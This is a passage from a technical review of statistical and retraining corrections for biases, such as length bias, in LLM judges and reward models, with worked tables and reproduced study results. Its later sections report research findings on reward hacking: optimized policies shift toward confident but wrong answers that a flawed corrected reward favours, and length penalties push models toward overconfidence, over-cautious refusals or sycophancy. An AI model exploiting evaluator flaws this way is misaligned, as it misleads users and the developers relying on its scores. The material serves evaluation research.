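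*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared the two approaches on 14 benchmarks where several people had rated or labelled each item. The aim was to predict the spread of the human ratings as well as their average. The measure was the distance between the judge's distribution and the human one, which is 0 when they match and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. The unmodified judge, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.565. The best post-hoc calibrator reduced this to 0.377, and LoRA fine-tuning reduced it to 0.338. The calibrator therefore achieved about five sixths of fine-tuning's improvement without changing the judge.

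Lyu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the judge's internal activations, reached 0.352. It trains about 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for fine-tuning, but both methods need access to the model's internals.

A calibrator does well on this test partly because it can learn patterns in the human ratings. It can learn that a benchmark's raters rarely give the lowest mark, for example, and shift all the judge's ratings accordingly. But these calibrators use only the judge's output. If the judge assigns the same probabilities to each rating for a padded answer and a good concise one, the calibrator gives both answers the same corrected probabilities. To remove a length bias, the calibrator would also need the answer's length as an input.

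*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does test length bias. It compares an ordinary reward model, with a length penalty subtracted from its scores, to reward models trained under an extra constraint meant to weaken their reliance on length. Language models trained with the constrained reward models had higher win rates against their starting model than those trained with the length penalty. The constraint changes how the reward model learns from its data, not the data, so the result supports retraining in general more than counterfactual pairs. The adjustment used for comparison, a fixed penalty, is also the crudest kind of statistical adjustment.

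*HARVE* also outperformed retraining, but it edits the evaluator instead of correcting finished scores. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested both calibration and training on one bias benchmark. It calibrated closed-weight judges and trained open-weight ones, so any difference in results could come from the judges rather than the correction method.

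None of these experiments compares a length regression with retraining on lengthened answers for the same evaluator. In the main studies of each method, Huang and colleagues compared their curve with a length penalty, another statistical adjustment, while Zhou and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues compared their retrained evaluators with other trained ones. A decisive test would need human verdicts on pairs where the longer answer is better and on pairs where it is worse, to detect overcorrection by either method.

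### Changing the judge's instructions

Users of an LLM judge can also try to reduce bias without regression or retraining, by changing the prompt or combining several verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine such strategies on five judges. The strongest on MT-Bench asked the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie.

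Soumik measured agreement with human preferences on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and measured bias separately on 50 pairs. Each pair contained an answer and a longer version that a language model had tried to write without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so an unbiased judge scores zero. The table shows both measures before and after the combined strategy.

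| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 → 69.5 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 → 71.0 | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 → 69.5 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 → 65.7 | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 → 65.5 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Agreement with people rose for four judges, and the same four shifted toward longer answers. With 50 pairs, a change of 0.12 could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's change of 0.32 is harder to attribute to chance. A judge can evidently agree more with people while becoming more biased toward length, and none of the strategies reduced that bias for every judge.

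Some of the gain in agreement may come from ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties before the change and 16% after. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, the combined strategy cut GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 65%.

The expanded answers also show how hard it is to make a clean rewrite. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expanded version was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score every pair by actual length. No human checked whether the extra detail made the longer answers more useful, so d may not be zero.

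To check for overcorrection, Soumik added 25 pairs, each containing a thorough answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, both before and after the combined strategy was applied. This test would probably detect a judge that had come to penalise length, but it would not detect one that preferred length for its own sake.

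### What each method requires

The table compares four methods described so far. "Labelled sample" means correcting an average with human labels, as prediction-powered inference does.

| Requirement | Regression or fitted curve | Labelled sample | Multicalibration | Retraining on rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the evaluator's weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| New human labels | None to fit it, some to check its assumption | Yes, for a random sample of outputs | Yes, preferably thousands | Often none to train, some to check for overcorrection |
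| A measurable feature | Yes, for every answer | No | No, if the embedding reflects the bias | No, a description is enough |
| Reliable rewrites | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compute | Seconds on one processor | Almost none | Embeddings and small decision trees | Generating rewrites and training on GPUs |
| Reversible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by going back to the old evaluator |
| Corrects single verdicts | Yes for reward scores, no for leaderboard ratings | No | Yes | Yes |

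A small number of human labels may not be enough even for a simple correction. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested rescaling a judge's scores to match human ratings and found no reliable benefit with fewer than about 40 rated examples. Cao and colleagues similarly found that reweighting with 32 labels per source made two of the four judges slightly less accurate, while reweighting with 128 improved all four.

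Post-hoc methods can also require a lot of computation each time they are used. Reweighting compares each pair of answers on 87 attributes in both answer orders, which takes 174 calls to the judge. A fine-tuned judge can give its verdict in one call. Zhou and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs to train their judges, but a developer has to train a judge only once.

Being able to reverse a correction matters most when an analyst later finds that it was wrong. If a leaderboard's operators have kept the raw votes, they can refit the regression and republish every past rating the same day. After retraining an evaluator, a developer has to score all the old answers again before comparing them with new ones. If the developer has already used the evaluator's scores to train another model, neither kind of correction will undo the effect on that model.

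## Carrying a correction over to new models and domains

Estimating a correction takes human labels, rewritten answers or computing time, so developers want to reuse it when a new model comes out or when they start grading a new kind of task. Whether it still works depends on what has changed since they estimated it.

The prompts may differ, for instance because users now ask more coding questions. The share of correct answers may differ because the new model is stronger or weaker. The evaluator's error rates may also differ, so that it catches 70% of one model's wrong answers but only 50% of another's. Landesberg and Narayan stress that error rates can change even when the prompts stay the same, because a new model writes in a new style, which the evaluator may favor.

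These changes often happen together. Harder prompts, for example, lower the share of correct answers and may also make the wrong ones harder to catch. It still helps to consider each change separately, because a correction can still work after one change and fail after another.

### When only the share of correct answers changes

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and neither depends on the share of answers that are correct. In a simulation to test this, Lee and colleagues kept the judge's error rates fixed and made half of the test answers correct, but varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the calibration set's share differed from the test set's.

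The table shows what each method would estimate, given plenty of data, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge passes 60% of the test answers, although only 50% are correct.

| Correct answers in calibration set | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 60% | 66% |

PPI goes wrong because its rectifier depends on the mix of answers. When 25% of answers are correct, this judge's pass rate is 20 points too high, but on the test answers it is only 10 points too high. PPI++ does worse because it starts from the human average in the calibration set and adjusts it only partway using the judge's scores.

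Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the pattern on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers. Their own method, Causal Judge Evaluation, fits a curve that predicts trusted labels from judge scores. When they changed the share of wins in the calibration set from about 51% to 30% or 70%, its estimates were off by 14 points in one direction or the other, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. But when the calibration set had the same share of wins as the data being evaluated, the curve was much more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points against 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

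The next table shows which corrections still work when only one thing changes. In a new mix of prompts, the proportions of each kind of prompt change, but the judge and the model are both as accurate as before on each kind.

| Correction | New mix of prompts | New share of correct answers | New error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Only if error rates are equal across kinds of prompt | Yes | No |
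| PPI | Only if the average error is equal across kinds of prompt | No | No |
| Reweighting by kind of prompt | Yes, if the old sample covers the new prompts | No | No |
| Refitting on labels for the new outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A shared correction that favours the wrong model

A correction can make scores less accurate than leaving them uncorrected if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a developer has human labels for model A's answers and uses them to correct the scores of both A and a new model, B. The judge recognises correct answers from both models equally well, but it catches a smaller share of B's wrong answers.

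| Model | Truly correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 72% | 70% | 55% |

A is actually 5 points better than B, but the raw scores put B ahead by 6 points, and the shared correction widens that lead to 10. A correction that uses the same error rates for both models divides the raw gap by Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. If the judge is imperfect but better than chance, a shared Rogan-Gladen correction therefore always enlarges the raw gap and never reverses it, even when the raw scores favour the wrong model. Labelling more of A's answers would narrow the interval but not correct this error.

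Fiedler derives the size of the error, which in this example is

error in B's estimate = [θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity] / J

where θ is B's true accuracy, the changes run from A to B, and J is the judge's J on A's answers. That gives (0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.2) / 0.6, or 15 points, which is the difference between 70% and 55%.

This can happen even if the judge stays the same. Suppose it catches 80% of short wrong answers and 40% of long ones, whichever model wrote them. If three quarters of A's wrong answers are short, its specificity on A is 0.7. If only a quarter of B's are short, its specificity on B is 0.5. The judge's length bias therefore makes a correction estimated on one model wrong for the other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could break their assumption in this way, and suggest estimating separate error rates for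 short and long answers. That would fix this example, but only if the developer knows that length is the problem.

Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the only labels are for A. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is right on average for a model without its own labels only if its tuning weight equals 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The advantage of PPI++ comes from having labels for the model it is estimating.

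### A real reversal

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in May 2026 with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The right answers are known, so every estimate can be checked. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions with written reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read the reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

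A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels only for Qwen's answers and applied the resulting error rates to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an existing one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

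| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw scores | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |

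Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 or 22 points behind. The 95% intervals, −49 to −19 and −34 to −12, both excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that it was worse.

Most of the problem was in sensitivity, the share of correct answers that a judge passes. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The other judge's figures were almost the same, 98% and 75%, so the cause may lie in Gemma 3's answers. Gemma 3 may sometimes have reached the right letter without explaining why, and a judge that couldn't see the letter could reasonably have failed those answers.

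PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma 3's lead by about 9 or 10 points, probably in large part because of chance in which questions were labelled. Mistral Large marked Gemma 3's biology answers so poorly that PPI++ gave its marks almost no weight and relied on the human labels. The PPI++ estimate of 81% for Gemma 3, against a true 77%, must therefore be close to Gemma 3's accuracy on the labelled questions. The Rogan-Gladen formula, used with labels for both models, avoided a confident wrong answer, but its interval with Mistral Large as the judge ran from −64 to +53 points.

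In law, Mistral Large greatly overrated both models, but the two errors happened to cancel, so the raw gap between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. The shared correction divided this gap by a very small J and made it about five times too large.

### What J and delta J can detect

Fiedler recommends checking the judge's J on each model and delta J, the difference between the two models' J values, before trusting a corrected comparison. A low J makes the estimates unstable. Delta J should be reported with a confidence interval, and if the interval excludes zero, the models should not share a correction.

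Both checks would have detected the biology failure. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, so its delta J was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13). Gemma 4's delta J was −0.35, and its interval also excluded zero.

The checks looked much better in maths, where the J values were moderate and both delta J intervals included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 3 well behind even though it was practically tied, with intervals that excluded zero for both judges.

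An interval containing zero doesn't show that the difference is zero. Mistral Large's delta J in maths was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02, so a substantial difference was still quite likely. According to Fiedler's error formula, the difference in error rates accounts for about 5 of the 7 points by which the correction underrated Gemma 3, which is enough to create a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

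Delta J can also be zero when the error rates differ. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and 0.8 for both on another, has a J of 0.6 in each case. If the second model is 60% correct, the judge passes 56% of its answers, and correcting that figure with the first model's error rates gives an estimate of 43%.

It would be better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's figures for Mistral Large support this. In maths, the difference in sensitivity was −0.06, with an interval from −0.10 to −0.02, so this comparison would have flagged a problem that delta J did not. In engineering, the interval for delta J again included zero, but specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma 3, with an interval that excluded zero. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, and the shared correction exaggerated Gemma 3's lead. Separate comparisons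 can still miss problems, since neither would have flagged the Gemma 4 judge in maths.

All these checks need labels for the new model, which removes much of the saving in labeling effort that made a shared correction attractive. A developer who has collected those labels might as well use them in PPI++. Sharing a correction is worthwhile only if the judge has had stable error rates across several models and the developer is willing to assume the next one will be similar.

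### Testing whether a calibration transfers

Causal Judge Evaluation makes this kind of check a routine step. Landesberg and Narayan do it as follows:

1. Collect trusted labels for some of one model's answers, and fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score and, optionally, the answer's length.
2. Use the curve to convert the judge's scores for a new model's answers.
3. Collect trusted labels for a small sample of the new model's answers, ideally 50 to 200.
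4. Average the difference between each trusted label and the converted score. If the average differs significantly from zero, refit the curve for that model or refuse to report a score for it.

Here f is the fitted curve, and the test asks whether

average of (trusted label − f(judge score, length)) = 0

They tried it on the Arena prompts from their reweighting experiment, with answers from five chatbot configurations. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the "trusted" labels at about 16 times the cost. The results therefore show how well a cheap model can substitute for an expensive one, but they would not reveal any bias in GPT-5 itself.

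A curve fitted to Llama 3.3 70B passed the test for a second run of that model, a run with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version told to give confusing, unhelpful answers, whose score it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error didn't invalidate the ranking, but it made the score itself meaningless.

Across all sample sizes tested, the calibrated scores ordered 94% of model pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw judge. The error bars improved more. The raw judge's 95% intervals never contained the true score in 50 repetitions, while the calibrated ones did about 95% of the time. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful version, so they describe how the method performs when the calibration transfers.

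A gap of 0.31 is easy to detect, and the test also detected one of 0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions to programming problems. But passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 100 labels would miss an average shift of 0.03 about two times in three, and a shift that small could still change which of two similar models looks better. The test can also miss errors that cancel out in the average, such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the differences separately in ten score bands, which would need more labels.

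### From one domain to another

A September 2026 audit, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, examined what happens when the task changes as well. In eight domains, including maths, summarization and code, judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. For each pair of domains, the audit fitted a correction to 24 labelled answers from one and tested it on 24 from the other. With 13 judges and two models writing the answers, this came to 1,176 transfers.

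The audit compared two simple corrections. Temperature scaling makes all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down. The table gives results for the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small judges. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. Before correction, it averaged 0.414.

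| Correction | Source of labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with reweighting | Old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All domains except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

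Fitting the correction on 16 labels from the new domain worked better than fitting it on 24 from the old one. The difference was large for Platt scaling and small for temperature scaling, probably because Platt scaling's shift reflects the old domain's share of correct answers. In a fifth of cases, the fitted Platt correction gave nearly the same probability to every answer, regardless of the judge's output.

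Temperature scaling may have transferred well because these judges were badly overconfident, and reducing their confidence helps almost anywhere. Even the best correction in the table lowered the average Brier score only to 0.243, compared with 0.25 for a judge that always assigns a probability of 50%.

A correction carried over from another domain can do more harm when the judge is better. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.052, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by 0.052.

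Reweighting had no effect. It was meant to give more weight to old questions that resembled the new ones, but the two sets shared so little vocabulary that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart perfectly. No old question looked much like a new one, so after the audit capped extreme weights, the rest were nearly equal. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which would normally be reassuring but here reflected the lack of similar questions.

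The audit also included a control in which the two populations overlapped, so reweighting was expected to help. It lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the exact weights did. Reweighting therefore probably failed on the real domains because they lacked overlap. A representation based on meaning instead of vocabulary might show more overlap between some domains, but the audit didn't test one.

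The difference in the share of correct answers between two domains was a weak predictor of the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 in the main set, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 with the second answer-writing model.

The difference can't be a reliable guide even in principle. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the rest a 75% chance, and is perfectly calibrated in the old domain. It might stay calibrated in one new domain, while in another the answers it rates at 25% are right 75% of the time and the others 25% of the time. Half the answers are correct in all three domains, but in the last one the judge's probabilities are off by 50 points on every answer.

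Unlabelled answers from the new domain can't show whether a borrowed correction is accurate either. If everything a developer can observe is consistent with accuracy of either 25% or 75%, any single estimate must be at least 25 percentage points off in one of those cases. The audit's formal test can prove that a borrowed correction is bad, but with 1,024 labels from the new domain it caught only 13% of the bad ones. Refitting the correction with 16 labels is a far better use of people's time.

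These results come from answers by two very small models, with only 40 questions per domain, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### Do retrained evaluators transfer better?

In principle, successful retraining makes the other corrections easier to reuse. If a judge catches long and short wrong answers equally often, its specificity stays the same when it grades a model that writes longer answers. But the retraining also has to work on answers unlike the rewritten ones in its training data, and that needs testing too.

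Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that a correction made by retraining carries over to new datasets and to text from a different model. They drew their training and test questions from different datasets, and used GPT-4o to write the biased training answers but Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the test answers. Retraining still greatly reduced the share of correct verdicts that a bias overturned, so the evaluators had evidently learned more than the phrases GPT-4o often uses.

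However, the test used the same 12 biases as the training data, and it can't distinguish an evaluator that ignores a stylistic feature from one that penalises it. The most direct check for unseen biases would be to train on 11 of the biases and test on the one left out, but the experiment doesn't do this.

The OffsetBias results come closest to such a check, because that training data targets general errors, not these 12 biases. When Zhou and colleagues added it to two reward models' ordinary training, the share of overturned verdicts fell by only about a ninth. Protection against one set of flaws seems to carry over only weakly to another. (Some of the flaws overlap, so the carry-over to a completely new bias could be weaker still.)

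Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, all three retrained evaluators agreed with the labels less often than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

| Evaluator | JudgeBench agreement (%) | RM-Bench agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 53.4 → 49.7 | 61.8 → 59.3 |
| Qwen reward model | 60.9 → 58.3 | 69.8 → 71.3 |
| Llama reward model | 60.6 → 56.6 | 67.3 → 70.1 |

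The reward models' losses on JudgeBench may be due more to the training method than to the data. Adding the extra examples under the Qwen reward model's ordinary method raised its agreement from 60.9% to 63.1%, but adding them under the new method lowered it from 62.3% to 58.3%. Differences of this size could also be partly due to chance.

These benchmarks measure overall accuracy, so they can't show whether the bias returned in a new domain. Testing this would require, for example, retraining an evaluator on chat answers and then measuring its length bias on code. Zhou and colleagues report results by type of bias, but not by domain or by the model that wrote the original answers, so their figures can't show whether a retrained judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on answers from a model released after the judge was trained.

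A developer can use a labelled sample to check whether a correction still works on a new model or domain, because delta J and Landesberg and Narayan's test work for any evaluator, retrained or not. If a statistical correction fails, refitting it takes only a few more labels. If a retrained evaluator fails, the developer can add a statistical correction to its scores, or identify what went wrong, generate new training pairs and retrain it.

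## Training a model against a corrected evaluator

A correction can fail on a new model just because that model writes differently. Training a model on corrected scores also changes how it writes. The training makes high-scoring answers more common, including answers that score highly only because the correction is wrong about them.

### How optimization changes the outputs

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the ideal result of reinforcement learning has a simple form:

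new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model. Suppose 99 of every 100 answers the starting model gives to a question have a corrected score of 0. The other answer is wrong but worded very confidently, and it scores 3. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^6, or about 403, so its share of the answers rises from 1% to 80%.

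The original answers are an example of an audit distribution, the fixed set of outputs a developer uses to estimate and check a correction. The trained model's answers are the policy-induced distribution. The evaluator's mistake affects 1% of the original answers and 80% of the trained model's, so a developer who checked only the original answers could easily miss it. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without any training. In 64 samples, the confident answer appears at least once 47% of the time, and the evaluator picks it whenever it appears.

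The size of a score gap matters as well as its direction. The confident answer's share would reach only 17% if a correction halved its lead to 1.5 points, although the ranking would stay the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that subtracting a feature usually changes the overall scale of the scores, which ranking benchmarks can't detect. Less drift after a correction may therefore reflect weaker optimization instead of less bias.

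### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. A length correction fitted to data pooled across prompts also depends on differences between prompts, where length may relate to score differently. The table shows an invented example with two questions and a straight-line correction.

| Question | Length (words) | Raw score | Corrected score |
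|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 100 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Why is the sky blue? | 200 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| Plan a week in Japan | 500 | 3.0 | 0.62 |
| Plan a week in Japan | 600 | 3.1 | 0.24 |

Before the correction, the longer answer to each question scores 0.1 points higher than the shorter one. Across all four answers, however, the regression slope is 0.48 points per 100 words, because the travel question has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting this estimated length effect reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero, but it also turns the longer answer's 0.1-point lead on each question into a 0.38-point lead for the shorter answer.

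The gap between the two questions' scores may be arbitrary. Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a model that scored every travel answer two points higher would fit the training data equally well. It would also make the same best-of-N choices, but the pooled slope would change, and so would the correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* avoids this by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting. In the example, the slope is then 0.1 per 100 words, and removing it gives the two answers to each question equal scores.

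### Re-testing two corrections under best-of-N selection

The same paper tested whether this happens with two published corrections: Huang and colleagues' fitted length curve, and the projection that removes a verbosity direction from a reward model's activations. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each of five reward models then picked the best answer to each prompt, with and without the corrections. The test used 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 maths problems, none of which were used to fit the corrections.

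On AlpacaEval, the curve reduced the average size of the pooled length correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, which would normally count as a success, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations for each reward model and the length-controlled rate at which an LLM judge preferred answers picked with each correction to those picked without one.

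| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve | Correlation, projection | Win rate, curve (%) | Win rate, projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
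| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The curve worked as intended for DeBERTa. Among the four newer reward models, it reversed a preference for longer answers in three and strengthened an existing preference for shorter answers in the fourth.

On the maths problems, the error went the other way. Before the correction, the four newer models had almost no within-prompt correlation between length and score, with an average absolute value of 0.02. Subtracting the fitted curve made all four favour longer answers, with an average correlation of 0.12. This is probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would give longer answers a bonus. The accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

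The test used the curve's default settings for every reward model, so γ, which sets the share of the estimated effect to subtract, stayed at 1. A smaller γ would probably have helped the three Skywork models on AlpacaEval, but it couldn't have helped AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already favoured short answers. A γ of 1.4, which worked best on RewardBench, would probably have done more harm. To choose γ well, a developer would have to look at the within-prompt correlations that the pooled check leaves out.

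The projection did better overall, but the comparison is not independent, because three of the five people who ran it had also worked on the projection, which Fein and colleagues introduced. A within-prompt test also suits the projection's design, since the projection estimates its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt.

The win rates are less clear. With the curve, they are all within two points of 50%. The lowest win rate in the table, 46.2%, came from applying the projection to AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though this removed nearly all of the model's length correlation. Of the models corrected with the curve, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B kept the strongest length preference, but the answers it chose still won slightly more than half the time. A low within-prompt correlation evidently doesn't guarantee better choices.

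### A length penalty that changed more than length

*Reward Bias Substitution* also trained a model with a penalty on length. The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Skywork-Llama-8B supplied the rewards. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt (four in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The training reward was

reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

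with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. For each value, the experiment trained four models from different random seeds for 600 steps.

The trained models then answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. "Discrimination" in the table is the chance that a model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

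| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. But the models trained with the largest penalty had TriviaQA accuracy 15 percentage points lower and stated slightly higher confidence. Training without a penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty must be responsible. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Even the top of that range is below the interval for λ = 0.

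When a length penalty stops optimization from raising the score through longer answers, it raises the score through more confident ones. The paper calls this reward bias substitution, and attributes it to reward models favouring confident wording and to the length penalty discouraging hedging.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of the growth came from falling accuracy. The experiment did not test whether the reward model gave the new answers higher scores because they sounded confident, or whether the trained models refused more questions. There may also have been little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, responses grew by only 12 tokens, and Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model penalised verbose maths solutions. The penalty pushed responses well below their original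 length, so it may have been too strong.

Other features can change too, and it is hard to predict which. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a similar length penalty left models prone to over-cautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence. The paper also analysed 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the post author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might encourage sycophancy. The models in the GRPO experiment were not significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user pushed back, but the starting model already did so often, which left less room for an increase.

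### Classifying the outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies the effect of a correction by comparing a model trained on the corrected score with one trained on the uncorrected score. It checks whether true quality changed and whether any biasing feature changed besides the one the correction was meant to remove.

| Change in true quality | Other biasing features unchanged | Another biasing feature changed |
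|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The paper classifies the GRPO result with the largest penalty as harmful bias substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the other feature. Its definitions count a change in the other feature in either direction, so a length correction that improved quality and also made a model less overconfident would be a "contaminated" success, though most developers would welcome it.

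Overcorrection can occur because the correction subtracted too much or because the feature was partly useful. The paper proposes training with a range of weaker corrections to tell which. If any of them gives better results than training with no correction, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably worth keeping.

A further label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the outcome depends on which audit set the developer used. In one simulation, the score contained a bonus that rose with the square of a biasing feature, so the estimated slope depended on the feature's values in the audit set. Changing only the feature's average value in that set reversed the sign of the correction and changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

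### Why audit data cannot tell the outcomes apart

According to the paper's first theorem, no measurement on the audit distribution alone can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit output.

A simplified version of the proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. The evaluator's score is their sum, and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated. Four developers use the same evaluator and correction to train four different starting models.

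If the features follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, training on a score changes a feature's average by

Σ (correlation with each feature × that feature's weight in the score) / β

The correlations are those in the starting model's own answers, and a feature's correlation with itself is 1. Suppose confidence and quality are uncorrelated and β is 1. Removing length from the score then changes average confidence by the negative of confidence's correlation with length, and average quality by the negative of quality's correlation with length.

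| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

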